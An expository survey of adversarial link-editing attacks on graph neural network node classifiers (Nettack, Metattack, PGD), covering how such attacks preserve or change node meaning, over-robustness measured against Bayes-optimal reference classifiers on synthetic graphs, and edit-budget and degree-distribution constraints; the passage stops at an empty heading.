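# Attacks on Graph Neural Networks That Preserve Meaning: Stealth, Detectability and Defence

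## Graph neural networks and how changed links mislead them

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that forms a network, such as papers that cite one another, people who know one another, or accounts that send one another money. It is usually used for node classification. A node's class might be a paper's topic or whether an account belongs to a fraudster. The classes of a few nodes are known, and the model infers the rest from each node's attributes and the links between nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use such models, including recommendation, drug discovery and fraud detection.

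Links are informative because similar nodes tend to be connected. They are also a weak point, since almost anyone can add one in many networks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the first study of adversarial attacks on networks with node attributes, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) pointed out that spammers already plant false information in social networks and that fraudsters manipulate online reviews. A structure attack adds or removes links so that a model misclassifies nodes. But if enough of a node's links change, its most likely class may change too, and a model that revises its prediction accordingly has made no mistake. Researchers have to distinguish such cases from real errors before they can ask whether attacks that preserve a node's meaning are also harder to notice and repair.

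### A citation network as two matrices

The standard test case is Cora, a network of machine-learning papers sorted into seven subjects. *AHSG* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the attack of that name, reports 2,708 papers and 5,278 links in Cora. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) lists 5,429 links, so results on "Cora" do not always refer to the same graph.

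Researchers write such an attributed graph as $G=(A,X)$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where one paper cites the other and a 0 elsewhere. The attribute matrix $X$ has a row for every paper and a column for each of 1,433 words, with a 1 where the paper contains the word. Each paper $v$ also has a label $y_v$, its subject. Kipf and Welling gave their model only 20 labels per subject, 140 in all, but let it use the words and links of every paper during training, including the papers it would later classify.

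The model works by message passing. Each node starts with its attributes as a vector. In every round, or layer, it collects its neighbours' vectors, combines them in a way that ignores their order, and updates its own vector with the result. After two rounds a node's vector depends on everything within two links of it. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling combines vectors by a weighted average, and its two-layer form is

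$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so that its own attributes enter the average. The matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of links, including the self-link. The two square roots give a link between $u$ and $v$ the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, so a link counts for less when either node has more links. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the final scores into the class probabilities $Z$. Training adjusts the weight matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the known labels a low probability.

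Averaging over neighbours relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class or have similar attributes. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) measures it as the fraction of links that join two nodes of the same class, which is 0.81 for Cora. Some networks show the opposite, heterophily. On a dating site, for example, most people connect with the opposite gender. On synthetic graphs modelled on Cora, Zhu and colleagues found that a GCN reached 84.5% accuracy when 70% of links joined papers of the same class, against 71.7% for a neural network that used only the papers' words. When only 10% of links did, the GCN's accuracy fell to 37.1%, far below the words-only network's 74.9%. An attacker who adds links across classes creates the same low homophily around a chosen node.

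### One added link, worked through

Zügner and colleagues simplify the GCN by dropping the ReLU, so that the two weight matrices merge into one, $W$, and the scores become $\hat A^2XW$. Suppose there are two subjects, theory and neural networks. Each word typical of theory adds 1 to a paper's word score, and each word typical of neural networks subtracts 1. The model's margin for a paper is a weighted sum of the word scores of papers within two links of it. The model classifies the paper as theory if the margin is positive and as neural networks if it is negative.

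Paper P has a word score of +1 and one link, to paper Q, which also scores +1. Two other papers, R (−3) and S (−2), are linked to each other. Counting self-links, P and Q each have two links, so every weight between them is one half and P's margin is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The model therefore gives P a probability of 0.73 of being a theory paper. The attacker then links P to R without changing the trained weights.

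| Paper | Word score | Weight in P's margin before | Weight after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +1 | 0.500 | 0.389 | +0.389 |
| Q | +1 | 0.500 | 0.340 | +0.340 |
| R | −3 | 0 | 0.222 | −0.667 |
| S | −2 | 0 | 0.136 | −0.272 |

The margin drops to −0.21 and the probability of theory to 0.45, so the model classifies P under neural networks, even though the words in P and Q are unchanged. The margin falls partly because of the new neighbour and partly because P and Q now carry less weight. S also changes the outcome, although it is not directly linked to P. Without S's contribution, the margin would have stayed positive, at +0.06. This indirect influence is why an attacker can sometimes cause a wrong prediction by editing only other nodes, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack.

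P is easy to attack because it has only one neighbour. If it had ten neighbours like Q, the same added link would leave its margin at +1.30. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern at scale in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. With one edit per target on Cora and no retraining, six published attacks made a plain GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of the papers it had classified correctly. A naive method that picks links by degree and attributes, without gradients, reached 13%. Well-connected nodes were much more resistant, with misclassification rates between 5% and 28% even with no defence. Earlier studies had mostly chosen targets by the model's confidence and at random, which included few well-connected nodes, so their success rates probably overstate how effective the attacks are.

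### What the attacker optimises

The attacker looks for the permitted graph on which the model does worst:

$$\max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\ \mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G),Y\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L\big(f_{\theta}(G'),Y\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\theta$ its weights, $Y$ the labels, $\mathcal L$ the loss, and $\Phi(G)$ the set of graphs the attacker may produce. Most work limits this set to graphs made with at most $\Delta$ edits, sometimes with further conditions on the graph's statistics. Even a small $\Delta$ allows a huge number of graphs. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, each a possible edit, so there are some 6.7 trillion ways to make two edits. A link is also either present or absent, so the attacker cannot adjust it slightly in a helpful direction, as one can with the brightness of a pixel. Practical attacks therefore approximate,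 either by choosing one edit at a time or by temporarily treating links as fractional.

The graph $G'$ in the second half of the formula is the one the model trains on, and it differs between evasion and poisoning. In evasion, the operator trains on the clean graph, so $G'=G$, and the attacker edits it afterwards. In poisoning, the attacker edits the graph before training, so $G'=\hat G$. Poisoning is the harder problem because every candidate edit changes the weights as well as the input. Zügner and colleagues nonetheless regard it as more realistic for node classification, where the operator usually trains on the same graph that contains the nodes to classify.

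Attacks also differ in their aim and in what the attacker knows. A single-node attack tries to flip one chosen prediction, as in the example of P, whereas a whole-graph attack tries to lower accuracy over all test nodes, regardless of which ones fail. A white-box attacker knows the data, the model and its trained weights. A grey-box attacker has the data and the training labels but not the model, and so trains a surrogate model and attacks that, hoping the damage carries over to the target. A black-box attacker lacks the labels as well; the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) uses this difference to separate grey-box from black-box attacks.

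### How the recurring attacks choose their links

The same few attacks appear in nearly every comparison. The random baseline changes links at random. DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally", also picks links at random, but removes them only within a class and adds them only between classes. Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, targets one node. At each step it makes the permitted edit that most favours a wrong class for that node in a surrogate model, skipping edits that would noticeably shift the graph's degree distribution (how many nodes have one link, two links and so on).

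*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which poisons the whole graph. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, computes how changing each link would affect the loss after training, changes the link with the strongest effect, and repeats. The Meta-Self variant calculates that loss using the surrogate model's own predictions for the unlabelled nodes. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) brought projected gradient descent (PGD) to graphs. PGD gives every possible edit a value between 0 and 1 and improves all the values together while keeping their sum within the budget. It then uses the values as probabilities for drawing the actual edits.

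The remaining attacks are variations on following the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each link. GradArgmax greedily takes the edit with the largest gradient. EpoAtk also explores other candidates, because the edit with the largest gradient can be a poor one. GraD removes the influence of the model's confidence in each node, so the attacker can make full use of the budget.

Comparisons between these attacks can mislead when one of them is tested at a stage it was not designed for. Yuan and colleagues changed 10% of Cora's links and found that Meta-Self, a version of Metattack, lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 82.3% to 80.9%, no further than random edits did. But they had trained that GCN on the clean graph, and Metattack is designed to disrupt training. When they attacked ProGNN, a defended model, before training, Meta-Self lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 65.9%, while random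 edits lowered it only to 79.4%.

### Four properties that come apart

Papers on these attacks easily conflate "few edits", "unnoticeable" and "preserves the meaning of the graph". There are four different properties to distinguish. An attack preserves a node's semantics if the edited graph still supports the same class for that node, which can be tested with a reference classifier as a stand-in for the truth. Stealth is the attacker's aim of leaving no sign, which in practice means obeying some rule, such as keeping the degree distribution unchanged. Detectability is how well a defender can tell that someone attacked the graph, or which links are false. Defensibility is how much accuracy a defence recovers.

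An attack that is hard to detect can still change what nodes mean. For example, an attacker can delete a link between two theory papers and another between two neural-network papers, then link each theory paper to a different one of the neural-network papers. Every paper has as many links as before, so checking degrees does not reveal the change, but any of these papers that had no other links is now connected only to the other subject. Yuan and colleagues use repeated swaps of this kind to change the meaning of two nodes in a small two-class graph.

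An attack that obeys a stealth rule can still be easy to detect, because the defender may look at something the rule does not cover. Nettack protects the degree distribution, but its edits still tend to leave a trace in the high-frequency part of the adjacency matrix's spectrum. The designers of the SVD-GCN defence built on that trace, according to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023). A stealthy attack is also not necessarily harder to defend against. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, a single Nettack edit made a plain GCN misclassify 29.6% of its Cora targets, but only 6.8% when the model was GNNGuard, which filters links between dissimilar nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues used no stealth rule beyond a budget and designed each attack around the defence it faced. They found that most of the seven defences they tested did little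 or no better than an undefended GCN.

Detecting an attack is different from undoing its effect. An operator who knows yesterday's total number of links can know that forty are missing without knowing which ones to restore. A model can also resist false links without identifying them. Soft-Median-GDC, one of the seven defences, does this by replacing the average over neighbours with a softened median, which reduces the influence of any one unusual neighbour.

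After the attack, paper P has one link to each subject. In a network where both subjects are equally homophilous, those two links roughly cancel, and P's own words still favour theory. P's meaning has therefore survived, and the misclassification is the model's error. But if P and R have no words in common, a defender who compares the vocabulary of linked papers will spot the false link, so an attack can preserve semantics and still be highly detectable. Deleting the link then restores the margin to 1, so such an attack can also be completely defended against.

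Measurements by Yuan and colleagues support the same conclusion. On synthetic graphs, where the true classes are known, their reference classifier was right both before and after the attack for 83.2% of nodes under PGD and 78.3% under GraD, so PGD preserved more meaning. On Cora, a defence that removes links between papers with few shared words raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points after PGD and by 3.0 after GraD, so the attack that preserved more meaning was easier to repair. The two measurements come from different graphs, so the comparison is loose, but it is enough to rule out using preserved meaning as a proxy for resistance to defence.

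## When an altered graph still says the same about a node

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image classification, where a person can easily check by looking at the picture that an attack hasn't changed the correct label. If the picture still shows a cat and the model calls it a dog, the model is wrong. Nobody can check a citation network such as Cora this way, because two drawings of it that differ by forty links look equally tangled, whether or not those links have changed the correct subject of several papers.

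Researchers therefore kept the part of the image definition they could compute, the size of the change. They count edited links and assume that a small number leaves every node's class unchanged. This assumption is weaker for graphs than for images because most nodes have very few links. A budget of 5% on Cora allows 263 edits, and an attacker who concentrates them can give dozens of nodes more new neighbours than they originally had. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* and proposed a definition that does not rely on it.

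### A reference classifier in place of the eye

No oracle can report which class a graph supports for a given node, so Gosch and colleagues let a reference classifier $g$ stand in for one. Write $f$ for the model under attack, $G$ for the clean graph and $\tilde G$ for the edited one. The edited graph is adversarial for $f$ at node $v$ if

1. $f(G)_v=g(G)_v$, so the model was right to begin with;
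2. $g(\tilde G)_v=g(G)_v$, so the edits preserve the node's meaning;
3. $f(\tilde G)_v\neq g(G)_v$, so the model's prediction has changed.

Condition 1 excludes nodes the model already misclassified, because ordinary accuracy counts those. Earlier work measured condition 3 and assumed condition 2 held.

Once there is a reference classifier, it can also expose the opposite failure. The edited graph is an over-robust example for $f$ at $v$ if

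1. $f(G)_v=g(G)_v$, as before;
2. $g(\tilde G)_v\neq g(G)_v$, so the edits have changed the node's meaning;
3. $f(\tilde G)_v=g(G)_v$, so the model still gives the old answer.

For a node that the model classified correctly at first, there are then four possible outcomes:

| | Model keeps its prediction | Model changes its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reference classifier unchanged | Justified robustness | Adversarial example |
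| Reference classifier changed | Over-robust example | Justified revision (with two classes) |

A conventional evaluation uses only the columns, counting every case on the left as robustness and every case on the right as a successful attack, so it misjudges the whole bottom row. For example, a model that labels every paper "theory" has perfect conventional robustness because no edit can change its output. It has no adversarial examples under the new definition either, but every edit that moves a theory paper into another subject is an over-robust example for it.

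Both parts of the idea had precedents in work on images. Suggala and colleagues used a reference classifier in 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues described over-robust models in 2020, with people supplying the labels. For graphs, it was difficult to find a trustworthy $g$.

### A random graph whose best classifier is known

Gosch and colleagues got around this by generating their own graphs. If the recipe for a graph is known, so is the best possible way to classify its nodes. They used the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which adds nodes one at a time. For each new node $i$, the recipe

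1. tosses a fair coin to choose the class $y_i$, 0 or 1;
2. draws the attributes $x_i$ from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with spread $\sigma$, centred on $\mu$ for class 1 and on $-\mu$ for class 0;
3. links $i$ to each earlier node with probability $p$ if the two share a class and $q$ if they do not.

The graph is homophilous when $p$ is larger than $q$. The distance between the two centres is $K\sigma$, so $K$ controls how well the attributes predict a node's class. At $K=0.1$ they are nearly useless, and at $K=5$ they are almost enough to determine the class on their own.

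Now let a new node $v$ join a graph whose other labels are all known. For any particular graph, the chance of error is one minus the probability of the class chosen. Choosing the more probable class therefore minimises the error on every graph, and so on average. A classifier that does this is called Bayes-optimal. Because the coin is fair, the more probable class is simply the one under which $v$'s attributes and links are more likely. The recipe draws each link independently once the classes are fixed, so the likelihoods multiply and their logarithms add. With $c$ for the node's original class and $\bar c$ for the other, the log-odds of $c$ are

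$$\Lambda_v=\log\frac{P(x_v\mid c)}{P(x_v\mid\bar c)}+\sum_{i\neq v}\log\frac{P(A_{vi}\mid y_v=c,\,y_i)}{P(A_{vi}\mid y_v=\bar c,\,y_i)}.$$

The classifier chooses $c$ as long as $\Lambda_v$ is positive. An existing link to a node of class $c$ contributes $+\log(p/q)$ to the sum, and an existing link to the other class contributes $-\log(p/q)$. Missing links count too, though very little: the absence of a link to the other class contributes $+\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$. When an attacker adds such a link, that small positive term gives way to the large negative one, and the log-odds change by

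$$-\log\frac pq-\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Yuan and colleagues, who reuse this test to judge their attack AHSG, give the exact probabilities as $p=0.6326\%$ and $q=0.1481\%$. With these values, the average node in a graph of 1,000 nodes has about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora. The first logarithm is 1.452 and the second 0.005, so each added link lowers the log-odds of the original class by about 1.46, which divides the odds by 4.3.

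### How many links it takes

For a node with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, only the difference between three and one matters for inferring its class, if the two classes are equally large and the attributes are uninformative.

| Links added to the other class | Neighbours (own class / other) | Log-odds of original class | Probability of original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 1 | +2.91 | 0.95 |
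| 1 | 3 / 2 | +1.46 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 3 / 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 / 4 | −1.46 | 0.19 |

The third addition changes the node's most likely class.

Attributes shift the point at which this happens. Under the Gaussian recipe, their contribution to the log-odds of the true class has a mean of $K^2/2$ and a standard deviation of $K$. At $K=0.5$ the mean is 0.125, less than a tenth of the contribution of one link. The attributes then do little except break the tie after the second addition, and for about 40% of such nodes they favour the wrong class. The third addition flips nearly all the others. At $K=3$ the mean is 4.5, about the same as the contribution of three links, and it would take six additions to flip a node with average attributes.

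Removing a link to a node of the same class lowers the log-odds by the same 1.46. Gosch and colleagues prove that no sequence of link edits changes the Bayes-optimal answer faster than adding links to the other class and removing links to the node's own, in any order and any mixture. Which node of the other class the attacker chooses has no effect on the Bayes-optimal answer, but it greatly affects a graph neural network, because the network averages the neighbours' attributes and some members of the other class have attributes similar to the target's. Depending on which neighbours the attacker picks, the network's answer can therefore change before or after the reference classifier's does.

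### How often an ordinary budget allows a change of class

For each of eight values of $K$, Gosch and colleagues sampled ten training graphs of 1,000 nodes with 21 attributes each. They added a test node to each graph, 1,000 times over. They then linked every test node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed and checked whether the Bayes-optimal answer had changed. The budgets ranged from one edit up to two more than the node's degree (its number of links), similar to the range in the original Nettack study. The table gives the percentage of test nodes whose class changed.

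| Budget per node | $K=0.5$ | $K=1.0$ | $K=2.0$ | $K=3.0$ | $K=5.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edit | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 edits | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 edits | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 edits | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
| *Best accuracy from attributes alone* | *59.0* | *68.4* | *83.4* | *92.6* | *99.3* |

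At $K=1.0$, three edits are enough to change the class of almost half the nodes, and a budget of degree plus two is enough for practically all of them. The problem lessens only where the attributes are so informative that there is little reason to use a graph. Budgets for a whole graph restrict the attacker even less, since the attacker may use most of the edits on a few nodes.

These percentages give the share of nodes whose class an attacker could change within the budget, not the share of successful attacks that did change it. An attack that stops as soon as the model errs may stop well before the node's class changes. The single link added to paper P, for example, fooled the model without changing P's class. But when Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack against a model that ignores links, it never succeeded, so it used its whole budget. Three edits then changed the class of 43.6% of nodes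 at $K=1.0$, close to the 46.8% in the table, although Nettack is not designed to change a node's class.

### Predictions that outlast the evidence

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many edits a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. They call the result $R(f)$. They then count again, this time including only edits that leave the Bayes-optimal answer unchanged, and call that $R(f,g)$. The over-robust share is

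$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose a node has four links and the budget allows four more. The third added link changes the node's true class, but the model keeps its prediction through all four additions. The conventional measure counts all four as robustness. Only the first two preserve the class, so half of the apparent robustness is over-robustness.

The main experiment used a deliberately weak attack, called $\ell_2$-weak, which links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar attributes. With a budget equal to the target's degree and $K=0.5$, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. The figure for a plain neural network, which does not use the links, was 35.6%, the maximum for any model against this attack, so by this measure the GCN was close to ignoring the graph.

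The figure depends heavily on the attack, however. Here are the over-robust shares at $K=0.5$ for the same budget:

| Attack | GCN | GCN with label propagation | Network that ignores links |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$-weak | 30.3% | 20.9% | 35.6% |
| DICE | 29.2% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Nettack | 11.4% | 3.6% | 26.4% |
| GR-BCD | 7.6% | 1.9% | – |

GR-BCD follows the gradient of the model it attacks, whereas Nettack relies on a surrogate. A stronger attack makes the model err sooner, which leaves fewer edits that could push the node past the point where its class changes. At $K=2$, the GCN's over-robust share under GR-BCD was only 0.6%. The 30.3% is therefore best read as evidence that there are large regions where the model fails to react, and it is a poor estimate of how far off a careful robustness test would be.

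With weak attacks, the conventional count can even reverse a robustness ranking. Under DICE, it ranked label propagation as the least robust method by a wide margin. Once Gosch and colleagues discounted the edits that change a node's class, label propagation was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5. The two counts gave similar rankings with Nettack and GR-BCD, which is a practical reason to prefer strong attacks even where nobody can compute a reference classifier.

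Label propagation spreads the known labels along the links by repeatedly averaging over neighbours while holding on to the original labels. In the combined version, the GCN's predictions fill in the missing labels. The effect of adding it suggests that much of the over-robustness comes from a lack of information. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses the known labels of a node's neighbours, but the GCN gets only their attributes when it makes a prediction. At $K=0.5$ those attributes reveal so little that the GCN's accuracy was 71.5%, against 90.3% for the Bayes-optimal classifier. A neighbour from the other class with misleading attributes looks like one from the node's own class. Adding label propagation raised the accuracy to 86.1% and cut the over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9%. Part of the measured over-robustness therefore reflects missing information rather than a failure to use available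 information. At $K=5$, where the attributes are informative, adding label propagation lowered the GCN's accuracy from 96.0% to 94.7%.

### Why robustness need not cost accuracy

A well-known argument about image classifiers is that robustness trades off against accuracy. The same tradeoff exists for these graphs under a fixed edit budget. At $K=1.0$, a model that never changes its prediction within three edits is wrong on about 47% of the graphs that Gosch and colleagues built at the limit of that budget, because the node's class has changed but the model's prediction has not.

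The conflict disappears once robustness means agreement with the reference classifier. Gosch and colleagues consider a single node added to a fully labelled graph and look for the classifier that minimises

$$\mathcal L(f)+\lambda\big(\lambda_1\mathcal L^{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2\mathcal L^{\text{over}}(f,g)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary error rate. The other two are the probabilities that some permitted edit produces an adversarial or an over-robust example. The weights $\lambda,\lambda_1,\lambda_2$ can be any non-negative numbers. The theorem assumes that $g$ is Bayes-optimal, that the set of models under consideration contains a Bayes-optimal classifier, and that ties between the classes have probability zero. Under these assumptions, every minimiser is Bayes-optimal, however much weight robustness receives.

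The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a minimiser $f$ disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier on a set of graphs with positive probability. Then $f$ has a strictly higher ordinary error. The Bayes-optimal classifier agrees with $g$ on both the clean and the edited graph, so it has no adversarial or over-robust examples, and both its robustness terms are zero. Neither term can be negative for $f$, so the total for $f$ is also strictly higher, and $f$ cannot be a minimiser.

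The result is largely built into the definitions, because the most accurate classifier also sets the standard for robustness and so meets it automatically. The theorem still shows that, at least in this setting, the conflict comes from requiring the old answer after the evidence has changed. It does not show whether any common graph neural network can represent the Bayes-optimal classifier, and the accuracies above are not very encouraging. The robustness part of the objective is also not enough by itself. A classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes-optimal answer has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because it never meets the first condition of either definition, yet it is wrong about as often as a classifier can be.

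When a definition leaves out the reference classifier, the size of the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy can depend on which classifier one picks. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), a theoretical study from outside graph learning, uses the usual definition of error under attack, which has no reference classifier. It gives examples in which several classifiers minimise this error equally well but differ in ordinary accuracy.

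### Does the definition survive outside the synthetic graphs?

The CSBM is a very simple model, with two classes, Gaussian attributes and links that are independent of one another once the classes are fixed. It also lacks the few extremely well-connected nodes that many real networks have. Gosch and colleagues tested whether this last simplification matters by using a second model, in which new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. They found similar amounts of over-robustness, but the other simplifications remain.

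Nobody knows the process that generated a real graph, so nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal answer for it. Gosch and colleagues could only look for the same signs of over-robustness. On Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, they linked test papers to the most similar papers from one other subject until a GCN changed its prediction. For papers that started with a single link, this took a median of more than ten added links. Label propagation made the GCN less resistant to the added links and barely changed its accuracy (87.1% without it and 86.7% with it). They conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust.

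An innocent explanation is that a paper's words may identify its subject so clearly that ten links to papers on another subject should not matter. A rough calculation casts doubt on this as a full explanation. If each link carried as much evidence as in the synthetic graphs, ten such links against one to the paper's own subject would favour the other subject by about half a million to one, and the words would have to outweigh that. Real links are not independent, so the true figure is surely smaller, perhaps much smaller. The conjecture is plausible but unproven.

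The definition also reduces a gradual loss of evidence to a yes or no. In the worked example, one added link lowered the probability of the original class from 0.95 to 0.81, and a second lowered it to 0.50. If the attributes favour the original class even slightly, the reference classifier still picks that class after both edits, so the node's meaning counts as preserved even though nearly all the evidence from its links has gone. Edits can therefore score highly for preserving meaning and still do a good deal of damage.

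A deeper difficulty is that the Bayes-optimal classifier treats every link as if the recipe had produced it, even those an attacker added. A fraudster who links to ten honest customers is still a fraudster, but the reference classifier would now class the account as honest, and a model that continued to flag it would count as over-robust. Gosch and colleagues have the opposite case in mind, where an adversary takes over an honest user's account and tries to stay undetected. There the new links are evidence of a real change, and a model should change its prediction in response. The definition therefore suits the stolen account much better than the disguised fraudster. Strictly, it tests whether the graph still supports the same class, and an operator who suspects that some links are fake may have good reason to discount the graph's evidence.

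Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) nevertheless applied the distinction in a later paper, *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, which studies a defence that trains a model on attacked graphs. If the training attacks may replace a node's whole neighbourhood, the model learns from examples whose class has probably changed but whose label has not. On a small social network, a model trained this way learned to ignore the links almost entirely. When the researchers also capped the number of edits at each node, the model became robust and still used the links. They also prove that a model given the clean test graph during training can achieve perfect robustness by storing that graph and ignoring every later change. Such a model would ignore legitimate changes too, which makes it about as over-robust as possible.

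Some tasks need no stand-in, because the right answer can be computed. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked models that count small patterns, such as triangles or rings of four nodes, in graphs of 30 nodes. An exact algorithm updated the true count after every edit, so the attack could be restricted to edits that left the count unchanged, and any new error was then certainly the model's. One model, I²-GNN, can in theory count any pattern of four nodes. On a scale from 0 (never fooled) to 1 (fooled on every graph at every budget), it scored 0.88 for rings of four when all edits were allowed and 0.76 when the count had to stay the same. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.41 for rings of four with one diagonal, and from 0.20 to 0 for triangles.

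Another way to guarantee that the right answer stays the same is to restrict which links may be added. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) studies recovering two communities from a random graph when an adversary may only make links within a community more likely. Such links strengthen the true division, so they cannot change the right answer, just as an extra link to a node's own class can only raise its log-odds in a CSBM. One standard method, which splits the graph using a matrix called the Laplacian, still recovers the communities exactly on a family of such graphs. A version that rescales the matrix by the nodes' degrees misplaces a constant fraction of the nodes, even though the added links make the true division clearer.

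The standard is even clearer for graphs that represent computer programs, because one can compare a program's behaviour before and after the change. In *Semantics-Preserving Node Injection Attacks Against GNN-based ACFG Malware Classifiers*, Zapzalka, Salem and Mohaisen therefore require the altered program to be semantically equivalent to the original, meaning that it behaves in the same way.

Citation and social networks have no behaviour to compare, and most general accounts of robustness still don't use a reference classifier. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) replaces the worst case with a model's expected behaviour over a neighbourhood of similar graphs, but it still defines that neighbourhood by a distance between graphs. Bahi's 2026 survey still defines an attack only by its budget and the loss. Bahi also doubts that real adversaries can rewire any link they like,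 which is a separate objection. A budget can allow edits that an attacker couldn't make, as well as edits that change what the graph indicates about a node.

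## Edit budgets and preserved statistics as limits on the attacker

Nobody can compute the true class of a node in a real network, so most published attacks follow rules that don't involve classes. The attacker can make only a limited number of edits, and may also have to keep certain statistics of the graph close to their original values. Each rule excludes some conspicuous attacks but can protect a node's meaning only indirectly.

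### Counting the edits

The budget that Zügner and colleagues set for Nettack covers words and links together:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-\hat X_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-\hat A_{uv}|\le\Delta.$$

Each word or link added or deleted counts as one edit. A global budget limits the edits across the whole graph, usually to a percentage of its links. A local budget limits the edits aimed at one node.

A 5% global budget on Cora allows 263 edits, which is a small share of the graph's 5,278 links but many times the 3.9 links of the average paper. Replacing every neighbour of a paper with $d$ links takes $2d$ edits, so the budget can replace the whole neighbourhood of 131 papers with one link each, or of 65 papers with two.

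New links also do the most damage at poorly connected nodes. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who sees the links but not the words or labels. Because a GCN gives less weight to well-connected neighbours, the attack picks the least central nodes and joins pairs that lie far apart. On the paper's version of Cora, with 2,485 papers and 5,069 links, a 5% budget allows 253 new links. These give a new neighbour to 506 papers, a fifth of the graph.

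A local budget stops attackers from concentrating all their edits on one node. Nettack usually sets this budget at the target's degree plus two, because well-connected nodes are harder to attack. That is enough to replace every neighbour of a node with one or two links, or to more than double the number of links of any other node.

Zügner and colleagues also require every edit to involve a node that the attacker controls. On Cora-ML, a retrained GCN classified only 1% of the targets correctly when the attacker controlled the target itself, but 67% when the attacker controlled five of its neighbours instead. If the attacker also leaves the target's own links unchanged, the restriction preserves the target's meaning in the CSBM, because edits elsewhere do not affect the log-odds in that model when the other labels are known.

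### The likelihood-ratio test on degrees

Nettack adds a condition on the degree distribution, which in many real networks roughly follows a power law: the share of nodes with $d$ links is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. Let $\mathcal D_G$ be the list of degrees in graph $G$, leaving out nodes with fewer than $d_{\min}$ links. Zügner and colleagues estimate the exponent as

$$\alpha_G\approx 1+|\mathcal D_G|\Big[\sum_{d\in\mathcal D_G}\log\frac{d}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\Big]^{-1}.$$

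They then compare two explanations of the data, one in which both graphs follow the same power law and one in which each follows its own. With $\ell(\mathcal D)$ for the log-likelihood of a list of degrees under the power law fitted to it, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda=2\big[\ell(\mathcal D_G)+\ell(\mathcal D_{\hat G})-\ell(\mathcal D_G\cup\mathcal D_{\hat G})\big].$$

The attacker may make an edit only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. A conventional test at the 5% level would reject only above 3.84, almost a thousand times higher. Zügner and colleagues chose the stricter threshold because, they argue, a person looking for manipulation would rather raise many false alarms than miss an attack. Two independent samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time.

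This limit is less strict than it sounds, because the edited graph isn't an independent sample. It starts as a copy of the original, with $\Lambda=0$, and diverges only as edits accumulate. Still, by a rough calculation for 1,500 tested nodes, the average of the logarithms in the formula can move by only about 0.2%, so the attacker has to choose edits that offset one another. Even an attacker who only adds links can do this, because a new link raises the average if it goes to a well-connected node and lowers it if it brings a node up to $d_{\min}$.

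The test does rule out attacks that steadily distort the degree distribution, since $\Lambda$ rose as Nettack made more edits without it. But the attack still succeeded under the test, and Zügner and colleagues concluded that their constraints did not hinder it. Gosch and colleagues also point out that not every real network follows a power law, and that the fitted exponent means little for those that don't.

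### Which words may appear together

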